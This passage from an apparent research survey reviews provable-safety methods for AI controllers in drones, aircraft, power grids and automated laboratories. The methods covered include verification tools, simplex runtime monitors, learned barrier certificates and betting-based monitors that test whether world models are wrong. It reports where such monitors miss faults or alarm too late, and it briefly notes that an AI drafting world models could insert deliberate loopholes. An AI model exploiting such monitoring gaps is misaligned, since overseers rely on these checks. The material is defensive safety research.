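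The networks that come with a full safety or stability proof are still very small. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report that only two tools solved more than about a tenth of the Lyapunov problems, although the network has just 275 parameters. The drone problem also uses a small neural network, trained to approximate a drone moving in two dimensions, in place of the equations of motion. The proof therefore covers the approximation, and someone still has to show how far a real drone could depart from it.

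The largest network in the 2026 competition classifies photographs and has 138 million parameters. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has more than a thousand times as many. But researchers have begun to prove properties of parts of language models. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) certified bounds on attention, the mechanism that weighs the words of a text against one another, in the first two layers of the 124-million-parameter GPT-2. These bounds hold only for inputs close to a given example and concern the model's internal workings, so they are far from a proof that the model controls something safely.

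Designers can make a network easier to verify, but this may reduce its accuracy. Ladner and colleagues describe image classifiers that researchers trained so that small changes to the pixels would provably not alter the answer. When each pixel could change by up to 2 levels out of 255, a standard network trained this way classified 84 per cent of the images correctly, and a verifier could guarantee the answer for 66 per cent. With changes of up to 8 levels, the figures fell to 57 and 35 per cent. Ordinary networks classify well over 90 per cent of the same images correctly, but without any guarantee.

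The verifiers are less trustworthy than Lean's kernel. One tool gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, another gave 58, and even the winner gave one. The organisers want tools to produce proof certificates eventually but don't require them yet. Rounding is another weakness, because many verifiers model the network with exact arithmetic, while the chip it runs on rounds numbers.

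AI may also help write verifiers. The runner-up, Vibecheck, was mostly written by Anthropic's Claude models over two months, directed by researchers at Stony Brook University. It scored 2,279 points to the winner's 2,344 and gave no wrong answers.

### Checking each action instead

If each action is checked before it takes effect, nobody has to analyse the AI itself, so its size no longer matters. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes the established way to do this, the simplex architecture, which combines an unverified main controller, a backup controller proved safe, and a verified monitor that switches between them. One example is Auto GCAS, which stops aircraft from flying into the ground. Its backup is a fixed manoeuvre in which the aircraft rolls and pulls up.

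A battery shows how the guarantee works. Suppose its charge must stay between 10 and 90 per cent. At each step the AI proposes to charge or discharge it by some amount, and demand from customers can shift the result by up to 2 points either way. The backup can move the charge by 5 points in either direction. If s is the present charge and a is the proposed change, the monitor allows the action only if

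s + a − 2 ≥ 10 and s + a + 2 ≤ 90.

When the battery is at 83 per cent, the monitor blocks a proposal to add 8 points because the charge could reach 93 per cent. It allows a proposal to add 5 points because the charge could reach 90 per cent at most.

The proof that the battery stays in range is another induction:

- **Start.** The battery begins between 10 and 90 per cent.
- **An allowed action.** If the charge is in range and the monitor allows the AI's action, the two inequalities keep the next charge in range.
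- **A refused action.** If the monitor refuses, the backup removes 5 points when the charge is above 50 per cent and adds 5 otherwise. From 90 per cent the battery ends between 83 and 87, from 10 per cent it ends between 13 and 17, and no charge in between leads out of range.

The battery therefore stays in range at every step, whatever the AI proposes. The proof uses no facts about the AI, so it holds however capable the AI is, provided the AI can't influence the battery or the demand in some other way.

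The backup has to be at least as strong as the disturbance. If it could change the charge by only 1 point, the proof would fail at 90 per cent, where demand might add 2. The backup also has to act in time. If it needed one extra step to start, demand could add another 2 points during that step. The monitor would then have to check two steps ahead, and at 83 per cent it could allow only 3 points of charging.

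Suppose demand can in fact shift the charge by 4 points. At 83 per cent, the monitor still allows the AI to add 5 points, and the battery may end at 92 per cent. The induction is valid, but its assumption about demand was false. With the right figure, the monitor would have allowed the AI to add at most 3 points.

To be safe, engineers could assume from the beginning that demand can shift the charge by up to 4 points. If it never shifts the charge by more than 2, they give up 2 points of useful charging whenever the battery is at 83 per cent. Over-approximation usually causes some loss of this kind, and keeping the loss small without relying on a false assumption depends on noticing when the equipment behaves differently from the model.

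### When nobody can verify the backup

The battery's backup is simple enough to prove safe in advance. For a group of aircraft, a good backup may itself be a neural network or a complicated optimisation program. Mehmood and colleagues' black-box simplex design drops the requirement to verify it. At each step:

1. The AI proposes an action.
2. The backup controller proposes a sequence of actions that begins with the AI's action and ends somewhere the system can stay safe indefinitely. A drone might land, for example, and a car might stop at the side of the road.
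3. A decision module uses the world model to check that the whole sequence is safe under every disturbance the model allows.
4. If it is, the module stores the sequence and carries out the first action. If it isn't, or if the check takes too long, the module carries out the next action of the sequence it stored earlier.

The module starts with a safe sequence and replaces it only with another safe one, so it always has a safe plan, even if both the AI and the backup controller fail. This guarantee requires an accurate world model. A module that refused everything the AI proposed would also meet it, so Mehmood and colleagues prove a second theorem. It shows that the AI keeps full control if it only proposes actions from which the system can recover, and if the backup and the module always recognise a safe plan when there is one.

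Two sets of simulations tested the design. In one, 12 robots started on a circle and had to cross to the opposite side without coming within 1.7 units of each other. The module rejected the proposed sequence ten times, but every robot reached its target, and no two came closer than 1.724 units. In a version with seven robots and 28 state variables, checking a plan against small random disturbances took about 2 milliseconds on a laptop.

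The other simulations used F-16 aircraft, each with 16 state variables, flying towards the centre of a circle. The main controller ignored the other aircraft. The backup used networks from ACAS Xu, a system designed mainly for encounters between two aircraft. The module required the aircraft to stay at least 1,500 feet apart, three times the distance that counts as a near miss.

| Aircraft | Closest distance with the networks alone | Closest distance with black-box simplex |
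|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175 feet | 1,602 feet |
| 4 | 5,342 feet | 1,600 feet |
| 15 | Collision | 1,500.5 feet |

With four aircraft, the networks alone were safe but forced long detours. Adding the safeguard module let the aircraft avoid collisions while staying much closer to their planned routes.

The result for 15 aircraft is impressive because the system has 240 state variables, far more than any system in the closed-loop competition. But the module checked each plan by simulating one exact future with no disturbances. Even the slightest wind would erase a margin of half a foot, although the extra thousand feet would still prevent a near miss. A reachable set that accounts for disturbances is easy to calculate for the robots, because their equations are linear, but would be much harder to calculate for 15 manoeuvring aircraft.

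Simulation speed is also a limit. The laptop simulated one aircraft 55 times faster than real time. At that rate, one processor would take about 16 seconds to simulate a minute of flight for all 15 aircraft, while the controllers choose a new action every two seconds. Engineers could divide the work among several processors. A late check wouldn't endanger the aircraft, because the module would follow its stored plan, but the AI would be in control less often.

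### Learned barriers in use

Engineers can also combine the two approaches by having a network learn a barrier and using it to filter actions during operation. *Transferable Neural CBFs via Generalized Closure* (2026) did this for an aircraft model that moves in two dimensions and for a four-rotor drone. The barrier networks had three hidden layers of up to 128 neurons. In the hardest tests, which began at high speed, the barrier classified 118 starts as safe, and none of these ended in a collision.

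In these tests, a hand-designed barrier combined with a backup check was just as safe as the learned barrier. The learned barrier's advantage was in which starting states it accepted. The 118 runs without a collision are weaker evidence than a proof. If the starting states were a random sample, the result would still be compatible with a collision rate of about 2.5 per cent.

Tests on real machines are less common. *Neural Barriers* (2026) required a Crazyflie, a 38-gram drone, to stay at least a metre from the centre of each obstacle. During flight, a network used about the last 60 seconds of data to learn how the drone's motion differed from the model's predictions. This could correct a slightly wrong model, but a guarantee that relies on the correction also depends on the next moment resembling the last minute.

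The controller also relied heavily on the laboratory setup. A motion-capture system measured the drone's position 120 times a second, but the velocity estimates were still noisy enough to disturb the network's predictions. Outdoors, a drone would have to use its own sensors to determine its position and find obstacles, and the proof would have to allow for errors in both.

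## What has been shown on power grids and in automated laboratories?

Power grids are easier to measure than a drone's surroundings. Grid operators' control rooms already receive thousands of measurements, and engineers have used the equations of power networks for decades. This is one reason provable-safety researchers often propose power grids as an early application.

*How AI Can Prevent Blackouts* (Dalrymple, 2025) uses the April 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal to show what is at stake. The blackout lasted about ten hours and killed at least eight people. Operators don't know exactly how close the grid is to failing, so they keep wide safety margins, running spare power stations at part load even when renewable energy is plentiful. In Britain, National Grid spends more than £3 billion a year on balancing supply and demand. A controller that could safely run the grid with smaller margins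 would save some of that money, and the present system gives researchers a baseline to improve on.

Grid safety can also be expressed fairly well in mathematics. Dalrymple gives as examples the requirements that the voltage never drop below a stated level and that a stated number of minutes of backup power always remain. Instruments can measure both. Ammann adds in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that the approach suits systems without chaotic dynamics, in which the choices of individual people average out. For example, the total demand of a million households is much steadier than the demand of one.

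### A thousand simulated homes

SAGEflex, an ARIA-funded grid project at Oxford, ran from 27 February 2025 to 26 May 2026. Britain expects to connect millions of electric vehicles, heat pumps and batteries to its grid, too many for one central computer to direct. Multi-agent reinforcement learning instead gives each device its own AI, which learns by trial and error to act well alongside the others. Thomas Morstyn, who led the project, identified the lack of rigorous safeguards as the main obstacle to industry adopting this method, according to the University of Oxford's *SAGEflex project to address lack of rigorous AI safeguarding*.

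The project's main result comes from *GradMAP* (Zhou, Zeng and Morstyn, 2026), which simulated 1,000 homes on a standard test network with 123 buses, the points where lines, loads and generators meet. Of these, 334 had a battery, 333 a heat pump and 333 a small generator. None had an electric vehicle, though the method could extend to vehicle charging. A small neural network runs each device. Every 15 minutes it receives eight numbers, including the electricity price, the state of the device and the voltage at its own connection, and sets the device's power. The neural networks do not communicate with one another.

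The training software repeats four steps:

1. It simulates 500 separate days of operation.
2. It calculates the voltage at every bus, then works backwards to find how much each device contributed to the total cost and to any voltage outside the limits.
3. It uses these results to make up to 80 small adjustments to the networks, and discourages any change so large that the results would no longer apply.
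4. At intervals, it raises the penalty for limits that the devices still break.

Training took 15 minutes on one workstation graphics chip, three to five times faster than a version that recalculated everything before each adjustment. On 31 test days that were not in the training data, the devices cost about 12 per cent less to run than under a simple baseline. That baseline leaves the batteries idle, holds each home at a fixed temperature and runs the generators at full power, so it is much easier to beat than the control systems grid operators use.

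The voltage was supposed to stay within 5 per cent of its normal value. On the one day that Zhou and colleagues show in detail, devices trained only on prices pushed it to 8.6 per cent above normal. Training with the voltage penalty lowered the peak to just under 6 per cent, removing about three-quarters of the excess, but raised the day's cost from $4,452 to $4,724. Training may still accept a violation if avoiding it would cost more than the penalty, and Zhou and colleagues do not prove a limit on how large a violation could be.

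Each network has 16 hidden neurons, compared with 300 in each ACAS Xu network, so a verifier could probably check any one of them on its own. But the voltage at one home also depends on what the other 999 devices do, so a proof would have to cover all the networks at once, together with the equations of the grid that connects them.

Limits that concern only one device are much easier to guarantee. In *LOOP-MAC* (2023), an earlier method for coordinating such devices, a neural network proposes a change from a schedule known to be safe, and a final layer rescales the change so that the result always stays within the device's limits. This guarantee holds no matter how badly the network is trained. But a thousand batteries that each stay within their own limits could still push the local voltage too high by discharging at the same time.

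SAGEflex also aimed to extend its software to ARIA's gatekeeper workflow and to tell the gatekeeper's developers what a grid would need, according to the University of Oxford's *SAGEflex*. About nine months after the project began, ARIA cancelled the award that would have paid for those developers. The research group's page, PSAL Oxford's *ARIA SAGEflex*, lists two key outputs, the study of 1,000 homes and a proposal for AI data centres to help steady the grid's frequency. Frequency falls when demand exceeds supply, and the data centres would help by letting a learned controller limit the power of their chips.

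A separate trial in London tested flexible data centres on real hardware. National Grid's *UK-first trial of AI Grid Technology* reports that software cut the electricity demand of 96 Nvidia chips by more than a third in under a minute without disrupting critical work. The trial lasted five days in December 2025 and used simulated grid events, according to Electrical Review's *UK-first AI grid trial cuts London data centre power demand* (2026). National Grid's evidence consists of measurements rather than a proven limit, so the trial provides no guarantee. The study of 1,000 homes also provides no guarantee, and it did not test real equipment.

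### Proven limits on power-flow networks

Researchers have come closer to a guarantee on a different task, called optimal power flow. Grid operators regularly need to find the cheapest generator settings that meet demand and keep every generator, voltage and line current within its limits. The calculation is slow because the equations are nonlinear. A neural network trained on solved examples can approximate the answer much faster, but its solution might break a limit under a pattern of demand that nobody tested.

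In *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*, Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues (2025) calculated how large such a violation could be. They let each load on the grid vary between 60 and 100 per cent of its nominal size and looked for an upper limit on the violation across all combinations of loads. The largest of their four grids had 793 buses and 503 loads.

Their verifier can only check a particular claim, for example that the voltage is never more than 20 per cent outside its limits, so they used it in a search. If the verifier proved the claim, they tried a smaller number. If it found a counterexample or ran out of time, they tried a larger one. The final number is always a valid upper bound, but it may be far above the true worst case because the search treats running out of time the same as finding a real violation.

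They also trained some networks to reduce a rough estimate of this worst case. The table shows the results for networks that predict the voltage at every bus. Violations are distances outside the permitted range, as a percentage of normal voltage. All figures except those in the third column are for networks with the extra training.

| Grid | Worst voltage violation in 5,000 tests | Proven limit, ordinary training | Proven limit, extra training | Closeness to lowest cost | Speed-up over a standard solver |
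|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 57 buses | 0% | 344% | 13% | 97.2% | 6,780 times |
| 118 buses | 2% | 132% | 38% | 98.8% | 10,754 times |
| 300 buses | 8% | 273% | 37% | 95.8% | 40,347 times |
| 793 buses | 5% | 5,300% | 35% | 98.8% | 60,397 times |

The true worst case for the largest grid lies somewhere between the 5 per cent found in testing and the proven limit of 35 per cent. The extra training greatly reduced the proven limit with little loss of performance, but 35 per cent is still far too high for an operator to rely on. For comparison, the Oxford study's whole permitted range was only 5 per cent either side of normal. Some results were much stronger. On the 57-bus grid, Giraud and colleagues proved that no line would carry more current than its limit.

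The fast networks also predict voltages that correspond to a slightly different pattern of demand from the one they received. On the largest grid, the predicted power at individual loads matched the real demand to only about 85 per cent on average. Small errors in voltage can also cause large errors in current, because the current through a line is roughly the voltage difference across it divided by the line's reactance, its opposition to alternating current. If the reactance is 0.0002 and the voltage error is 0.01, both measured relative to standard reference values, the current error is 0.01 / 0.0002 = 50 times the reference current.

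Giraud and colleagues also tested networks that predict only the generator settings, with a conventional solver calculating the rest. These meet demand exactly, but they are only 40 to 140 times faster than the full calculation. The verifier can't analyze the solver's repeated approximations, so the proofs cover only the generators, not the lines or the other voltages.

The proven limits on generator power remained large on the bigger grids. Giraud and colleagues consider this less serious, because an operator can directly cap a generator's setting but not a voltage or a line current. But capping a generator would also change the voltages, so a proof about the predicted voltages would no longer apply to the resulting grid.

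The proofs also cover only a single moment, while a guarantee against blackouts would have to cover a whole sequence of events. Giraud and colleagues leave for future work the limits on how fast generators can change their output. All four grids were benchmark models. Researchers have also worked with transmission operators on *MARL2Grid-TR*, a test for learned controllers that uses a detailed simulator from the French operator RTE. These experiments are closer to a real control room, but the grid is still simulated.

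### What ARIA's other teams produced

ARIA (2024) planned to spend £5.4 million on ten first-phase application teams, and £8.4 million on the second phase that it later dropped. It funded nine teams, according to the University of Oxford. Some had aims quite far from a guarantee:

| Team | Work | Kind of result |
|---|---|---|
| SAGEflex, Oxford | Learned control of 1,000 simulated home devices | Tested controller, without a guarantee |
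| HASH and partners | Pharmaceutical supply chains | Requirements and mathematical models |
| AstraZeneca | Simulation of medicine manufacturing | Model (planned) |
| Lindus Health | Better design of clinical trials | Optimised designs (planned) |
| Computer scientists at Oxford | AI that automates business processes | Guarantee calculated with PRISM (planned) |

HASH's team has gone furthest in describing its field. After interviewing supply-chain professionals, the team built a library of common processes and identified the most promising applications for safeguarded AI. According to ARIA, it is now working with industrial partners to build and test some of these applications. The interviews could prevent an expensive mistake, such as proving a property that no drug company needs, but they cannot show that a certified controller would deliver medicines more cheaply or reliably than the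 present system.

ARIA asked first-phase teams for requirements and draft models, so the lack of guarantees isn't a failure by the teams.

### Checking an experiment before the robot starts

In an automated laboratory, an AI chooses experiments and robots carry them out. Some dangers are easy to express as formal rules. *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (2026) describes a design with rules for container capacity, clearance between moving parts, maximum stirring speed and which chemicals must not mix. A simulation checks each plan against these rules before the robot starts. If a container holds 200 microlitres and already has 150 in it, the software rejects an instruction to add 60.

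Most laboratory rules exist only as text written for people. In *LabGuard*, Yang, Ji and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to translate such rules into a form that software can check. For each rule, the model must identify the substances involved, the robot actions the rule covers, the condition to check and how to respond to a violation. Given a rule against mixing hydrochloric acid with bleach, for example, the software checks what is in a container before the robot pours either one into it, and blocks the action if the other is already there.

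The team tested the translated rules on 70 unsafe scenarios and 30 safe ones:

| How the rules were translated | Unsafe scenarios caught, out of 70 | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| No safety rules | 7 | 1 |
| Text patterns | 34 | 9 |
| Trained language model | 41 | 7 |
| By hand | 54 | 4 |

The language model's rules missed 29 dangers. Better translation would have caught 13 of them, since the hand-translated rules did. No translation could have caught the other 16, because the software lacked the necessary checks, such as tracking the heat that a reaction gives off. In terms of the five links, the checker worked reliably, but the specification was incomplete.

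In another experiment, a deliberately weak robot controller had to pour a liquid. With all the safety checks switched on, violations fell from 2.8 to 0.6 per attempt, and the success rate rose from 10 to 40 per cent. But Yang, Ji and colleagues ran all their tests in simulation and didn't prove any limit on the remaining violations.

In *AEGIS*, Setty, Ramanathan and colleagues (2026) worked with a real machine, the Opentrons OT-2, a low-cost robot that transfers liquids. In their system, a language model first checks the robot's program against 22 written rules. One rule forbids a pipette tip that has touched a sample from then touching the control, which should contain none of that sample. This check is not a formal proof, because the model could misread the program.

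They tested it on 24 programs, 13 of which contained a planted error. The best version scored 0.97 on a scale where 1 means no missed errors and no false alarms. Two of the 11 supposedly correct programs, which came from published tutorials, did reuse a tip when they shouldn't have, and the score takes this into account. A checker that treated these programs as the standard of correct behaviour would have learned the mistake.

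A correct program can still go wrong when the robot carries it out, so the system also watches the pipette through a camera. Setty and colleagues repeated each planted fault five times:

| Fault | Caught with the standard setup | Caught when an AI model examined every step |
|---|---|---|
| Missing pipette tip | 5 of 5 | Not reported |
| Too little red liquid dispensed | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Too little yellow liquid dispensed | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
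| Too little water dispensed | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

Water is transparent, so a camera in front of the robot can hardly detect it. When the system did detect a fault, the robot took about 13 seconds to stop. That is fast enough to save the rest of an experiment, but not to prevent a reaction that begins as soon as two liquids meet.

These faults also matter to a formal check of the plan. The OT-2 has no built-in way to measure liquid levels, so software that tracks volumes has to treat every transfer as successful. Suppose the robot should remove 60 microlitres from a full 200-microlitre container and then add 60 of something else. If it removes only 20, adding the 60 brings the total to 240 and the container overflows, even though the plan correctly passed the check.

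Formal methods have worked best in small, closed systems. Setty and colleagues identify BioScript, a programming language for tiny laboratories on a chip, as the closest precedent. Its checker looks for unsafe chemical mixtures before a program runs. For larger laboratories, *Safe-SDL* (2026) calls for better formal models of chemical reactions and biological systems. In the meantime, it recommends leaving the AI planner unverified and limiting the damage its mistakes can do, much as a monitor and a backup controller do for a vehicle.

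*Making Self-Driving Laboratories Auditable* (2026) proposes planting faults and measuring whether the safety system blocks them, but so far it offers only a design and a test plan, without results. The design requires the laboratory to shut down safely when it encounters an unknown reaction or loses its sensors. Engineers would still have to find a safe way to shut it down, because a reaction continues after the robot stops.

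### Three specifications for a DNA synthesis machine

Laboratories also use machines that make DNA to order. Tegmark and Omohundro have proposed a provably safe version. People disagree about whether it is feasible, largely because they have different specifications in mind.

In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds takes the proposal to mean that the machine must prove each sequence safe for humans. He says this would require "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". Scientists do not yet know the function of much of the genetic material in the human body, so they cannot write a model that predicts every effect of adding more. He is surely right that this specification is far out of reach.

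Omohundro's answer is the biosafety board's list of permitted sequences. If L is that list, the specification is:

the machine makes x only if x ∈ L

Comparing a sequence with a list is an ordinary software task. Engineers would still have to prove that nobody can bypass the check or tamper with the list, which is a hard problem in computer and hardware security but involves no biology. The board would make the biological judgement, and the proof would not show whether that judgement was correct. The machine would also refuse every new sequence until the board approved it, which might be acceptable in a hospital but would frustrate researchers who design new sequences every day.

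Ammann proposes something in between, a cautious screen that could assess new sequences. Instead of predicting everything a sequence would do in the body, the screen would examine one step that Ammann considers necessary for infection. If P stands for the ability to bring about that step, the argument has two parts:

- **A scientific claim.** Every sequence that could infect people has P.
- **A check on each request.** The machine makes x only if an analysis proves that x does not have P.

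Together they imply that the machine never makes a sequence that could infect people. The screen would also reject many harmless sequences, because they have P too. Ammann acknowledges that these would include some useful medical treatments, and suggests eventually allowing flagged sequences for which a countermeasure exists.

| Specification | What the proof must establish | What people must get right | Useful sequences refused |
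|---|---|---|---|
| The sequence is harmless | It has no harmful effect on the human body | A model of the whole body | Few, if the model is precise |
| The sequence is on an approved list | The machine makes nothing else | Every entry on the list | All that nobody has approved yet |
| The sequence passes a cautious screen | It lacks a property needed for infection | The claim that infection requires that property, and a model of it | Some, including certain treatments |

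Ammann's screen requires far less science than a proof of harmlessness, but it still requires a model that never wrongly clears a dangerous sequence. Ammann says the full plan is too hard for current capabilities. The screen also covers only infection, so even a perfect screen would not show that every accepted sequence is harmless.

Omohundro's version is the only one of the three that engineers could start to build without new biology. Attackers could test it by trying to make the machine produce a harmless sequence that isn't on its list, and a single success would refute the guarantee.

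## How would anyone find out that the world model is wrong?

Most guarantees about physical processes depend on a world model, which makes them harder to refute than the guarantee for a DNA machine with an approved list. A proof checker can't find errors in that model because it checks the proof without comparing the model to the world.

Operating the system can expose an error in the world model only if it encounters a situation that the model gets wrong. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* describes a delivery robot that learns to navigate a warehouse mostly by using the main corridor. It has rarely taken one shortcut and has never met a forklift there, so its model predicts that the shortcut is safe. Nothing contradicts that prediction until a forklift appears. Errors can also stay hidden in systems that people use every day, as the Wi-Fi flaw behind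 KRACK did for more than a decade. A wrong assumption about a rare event may take years to discover, whereas feedback on a proof arrives in minutes and feedback from a red team in weeks.

### Can a model be true without being exact?

Andrew Dickson's 2024 argument against provable safety starts from the point that proofs apply to systems of symbols, so a proof about a machine is about a simplified description of it. His example is the lander that put the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. Engineers formally verified that the onboard software would not fail because of bugs, but this did not guarantee a successful landing or rule out a short circuit in the computer.

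Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about a fifth of the failure risk of Mars missions to software. About half of all Mars missions have failed, so on these figures perfect software would lower the failure rate only from about 50 to 40 per cent. Dickson expects guarantees about the physical world to cover, at best, rough approximations over short periods. Makers of self-driving cars have spent millions and have a strong commercial reason to want a proof that their cars won't crash, but none has one.

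Nora Ammann accepts in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that the guarantees are about a model, but denies that the model has to be exact. A model that states only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees can be true even if nobody can predict the exact temperature, and it is enough to prove that a part that melts at 80 degrees won't melt. It also needs less data about initial conditions, because the limit can hold for a range of starting states. In formal methods terms, the model has to be sound (everything it states is true) but doesn't have to be complete (every truth about the system follows from it).

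Ammann adds that modellers can often leave out small-scale detail. Google DeepMind trained a table-tennis robot in a simulation that used three extra springs to represent the soft rubber on the bat, and this was accurate enough for the robot to beat most people. But Ammann acknowledges that nobody had certified how much the simulated springs could differ from real rubber. The robot's success is therefore evidence that a simple model can be useful, but not that it is sound.

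### When caution makes a bound useless

A model that allows anything to happen is always true, but nobody can use it to prove that anything is safe. Ammann's reply therefore works only if a model can be broad enough to be true and still precise enough to rule out harm.

The earlier example of x − x shows how these aims conflict. Simple interval arithmetic can place the result only between −1 and 1. If any result above 0.5 would be dangerous, the calculation can't rule out danger, even though x − x is always 0.

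Physical models can have the same problem. Suppose a pump adds up to 1 litre of water a minute to a tank, and a drain always removes as much as the pump adds, so the level never changes. A cautious model that leaves out the connection between pump and drain allows the tank to gain up to 1 litre a minute, or 100 litres in 100 minutes. That model is true, but engineers can't use it to prove that a tank with room for 50 more litres won't overflow in that time. They can add the connection and prove that the tank is safe, but then their proof is wrong if the drain gets blocked.

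The voltage limit that Giraud and colleagues proved for their largest power grid is too loose for an operator to rely on. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023) describes an extreme case of a guarantee with little practical use, in which a monitor is so strict that it raises a warning on every input. The monitored system is safe but performs badly.

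Researchers have used verification tools to prove useful limits for simulated cars and drones with up to a dozen state variables. For small systems, then, Hatfield-Dodds goes too far when he calls it "risible" to claim that useful sound over-approximations are feasible. He may be right about large systems, because nobody has yet published a comparable result for a whole power grid or laboratory.

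### Monitors that bet against the model

The more precise engineers make a model, the more they need to notice when it is wrong. A runtime monitor can detect an error quickly if the model sets a hard limit, because a single accurate reading of 51 degrees shows that a limit of 50 is wrong. Ideally, the violation happens when it is harmless, such as when demand on a battery is unexpectedly large but the battery is half full.

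Probabilities are harder to refute. If a model gives a robot's move a 75 per cent chance of success, one failed move doesn't show that the model is wrong, so the monitor has to accumulate evidence. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (Kurečka, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2026) does this with imaginary bets. In its example, a robot moves left or right along a row of cells and slips one cell the other way when a move fails. The model gives each move a 65 to 85 per cent chance of success. In reality, a wind blows to the right, so 95 per cent of moves to the right succeed but only 55 per cent of moves to the left do.

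A simple monitor for the moves to the right could work like this:

1. It starts with an imaginary £1.
2. Before each move to the right, it stakes all its money on a bet that pays 1.1 times the stake if the move succeeds and 0.4 times if it fails.
3. It raises an alarm if its money reaches £20.

If the model is right, the bet loses money on average. Even with an 85 per cent chance of success, the average return is 0.85 × 1.1 + 0.15 × 0.4 = 0.995 times the stake. Ville's inequality then implies that the chance of ever turning £1 into £20, and so raising a false alarm, is at most 5 per cent, however long the monitor runs. With the wind blowing, the money typically grows by about 4.5 per cent per move, and the alarm comes after about 67 moves to the right.

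Kurečka and colleagues tested more flexible monitors of this kind on 925 combinations of a simulated environment and a model. In the 148 cases where the model was right, false alarms stayed below 5 per cent. For the wrong models, they compared each monitor with an ideal one that knew the true probabilities. Their best general-purpose monitor missed 5.0 per cent of the runs in which the ideal monitor raised an alarm. A monitor using the prediction-scoring method from *Alignment Monitoring* (2025) missed 15.8 per cent, and one that estimates the probabilities separately for each state missed 21.5 per cent. Even the ideal monitor raised no alarm in about a tenth of the runs with a wrong model, though each run lasted up to 10,000 steps.

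A monitor also has to track the right quantity. If the robot in the wind moves left and right equally often, 75 per cent of its moves succeed overall, as the model predicts, so a monitor that tracks only the overall success rate will never detect the wind. In grid worlds like this one, monitors that also used the robot's position detected nearly twice as many wrong models as similar monitors that did not. The monitor's designer therefore needs some idea of how the model might be wrong.

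*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out that software cannot directly monitor every verified property during operation. For example, one laboratory robot has no built-in way to measure liquid levels.

### Does the alarm come in time?

*Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (Cao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the betting method to check safety certificates during operation. For a system with random disturbances, a barrier certificate can be a danger score that is at least 1 in every unsafe state and never rises on average. If the score starts at 0.02, the chance of ever reaching an unsafe state is at most 2 per cent. The monitor bets that the score will rise.

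When the certificate was valid and the permitted false-alarm rate was 5 per cent, the highest false-alarm rate for any of 1,000 starting states was 0.9 per cent. With two invalid certificates, the alarm rate exceeded 5 per cent for about 80 per cent of the starting states. But when the team required stronger evidence early in each run, only about 47 per cent of the runs with an invalid certificate set off an alarm. One of the two systems with invalid certificates never became unsafe in a million runs. An alarm is therefore evidence that the certificate is wrong, but it doesn't always mean that harm is near.

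The team then tested a simulated robot arm controlled by an AI model. They introduced six faults, such as rotating the arm's commands by 90 degrees or pushing its hand with a constant force. An alarm stopped the arm.

| Evidence the monitor required | Permitted false-alarm rate | Runs in which the arm left its workspace, out of 180 |
|---|---|---|
| No monitor | None | 83 |
| More at the start than at the end | 10% | 65 |
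| The same throughout | 10% | 40 |
| Less at the start than at the end | 27% | 19 |

The most sensitive setting raised no false alarms in runs without a fault, although it allowed for many. In some of the 19 remaining failures, the arm left the workspace within 35 to 39 steps, before the monitor had enough evidence to raise an alarm.

With the monitor stopping it, the arm completed 10 of the 180 tasks, compared with 12 without the monitor. After Cao and colleagues used the recorded runs to correct the AI's commands, the arm completed 101 tasks under the same faults. This is a feedback loop about a wrong model, but it depended on the early failures doing no lasting damage.

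Learned world models can also be wrong without any visible sign. *When World Models Lie* (2026) tested safety methods on a real robot arm that had to throw a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. Under familiar conditions, every method prevented many failures. When the arm threw the tomato with unusual force, two earlier methods prevented few failures, and the warning score of one barely changed. The study's own method, which becomes more cautious as prediction errors appear, still prevented most failures.

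*World Models Dream of Success* (2026) examines robot world models that do not respond enough to signs of failure. One model detected 53 per cent of failures three-quarters of the way through an attempt, with a false-alarm rate of 10 per cent. After the researchers retrained it, it detected 70 per cent at the same point and false-alarm rate. The attempts came from the model's training data, so it may do worse on new ones.

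### Is monitoring pointless if there is a guarantee?

Hatfield-Dodds thinks runtime monitoring is an excellent idea, but says it would be "entirely pointless" for anyone who believed they had a guarantee. But the guarantee is that the system is safe if the world behaves as the model allows, and the monitor checks whether it does. Engineers who calculate the greatest load a bridge can carry have reason to weigh the lorries for the same purpose.

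This answers the objection to monitoring but weakens the guarantee. Once safety depends on a monitor that misses some errors and detects others too late, the claim about the real system is no longer a theorem. One commenter on Ammann's post, who works on the approach and sees it as one imperfect layer of protection among several, conceded that "guaranteed safe" is therefore a misnomer.

### Guarantees that expire

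Operators can also limit how long they rely on a model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest approving an AI for a fixed period, after which it must shut down or enter a safe mode unless a verifier approves it again. This partly answers Dickson's complaint about short periods, because a guarantee for the next ten minutes is useful if the system can always stop safely when the guarantee expires.

If a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong at each step, shortening the period a proof covers from 1,000 steps to ten raises the justified confidence from 37 to 99 per cent. But if operators renew the ten-step guarantee 100 times using the same model, confidence for the whole period falls back to 37 per cent. Making guarantees expire helps only if each renewal uses new evidence, such as measurements from the previous period.

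If those measurements show that the model is wrong, someone has to correct it and check whether the old safety claim still holds. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey, found little direct evidence that systems with continuously updated world models can be re-certified automatically. Until that changes, how long a guarantee lasts depends partly on how fast people can correct the model and recheck the claim.

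### Looking for missing cases

Researchers can look for errors in a world model before they show up in practice. Ammann suggests using AI to derive surprising consequences of the model, so that experts notice what they left out. She doesn't want AI to write the whole model, because it could introduce mistakes or deliberate loopholes.

An AI that examines only the model can find contradictions and implausible predictions, but someone has to observe the shortcut to find out whether forklifts use it. *Foundation World Models* proposes that the verifier mark the shortcut as uncertified and steer exploration towards places where the model is unreliable. The paper acknowledges that current estimates of a model's error are often static, and assume that the robot will keep visiting the same places.

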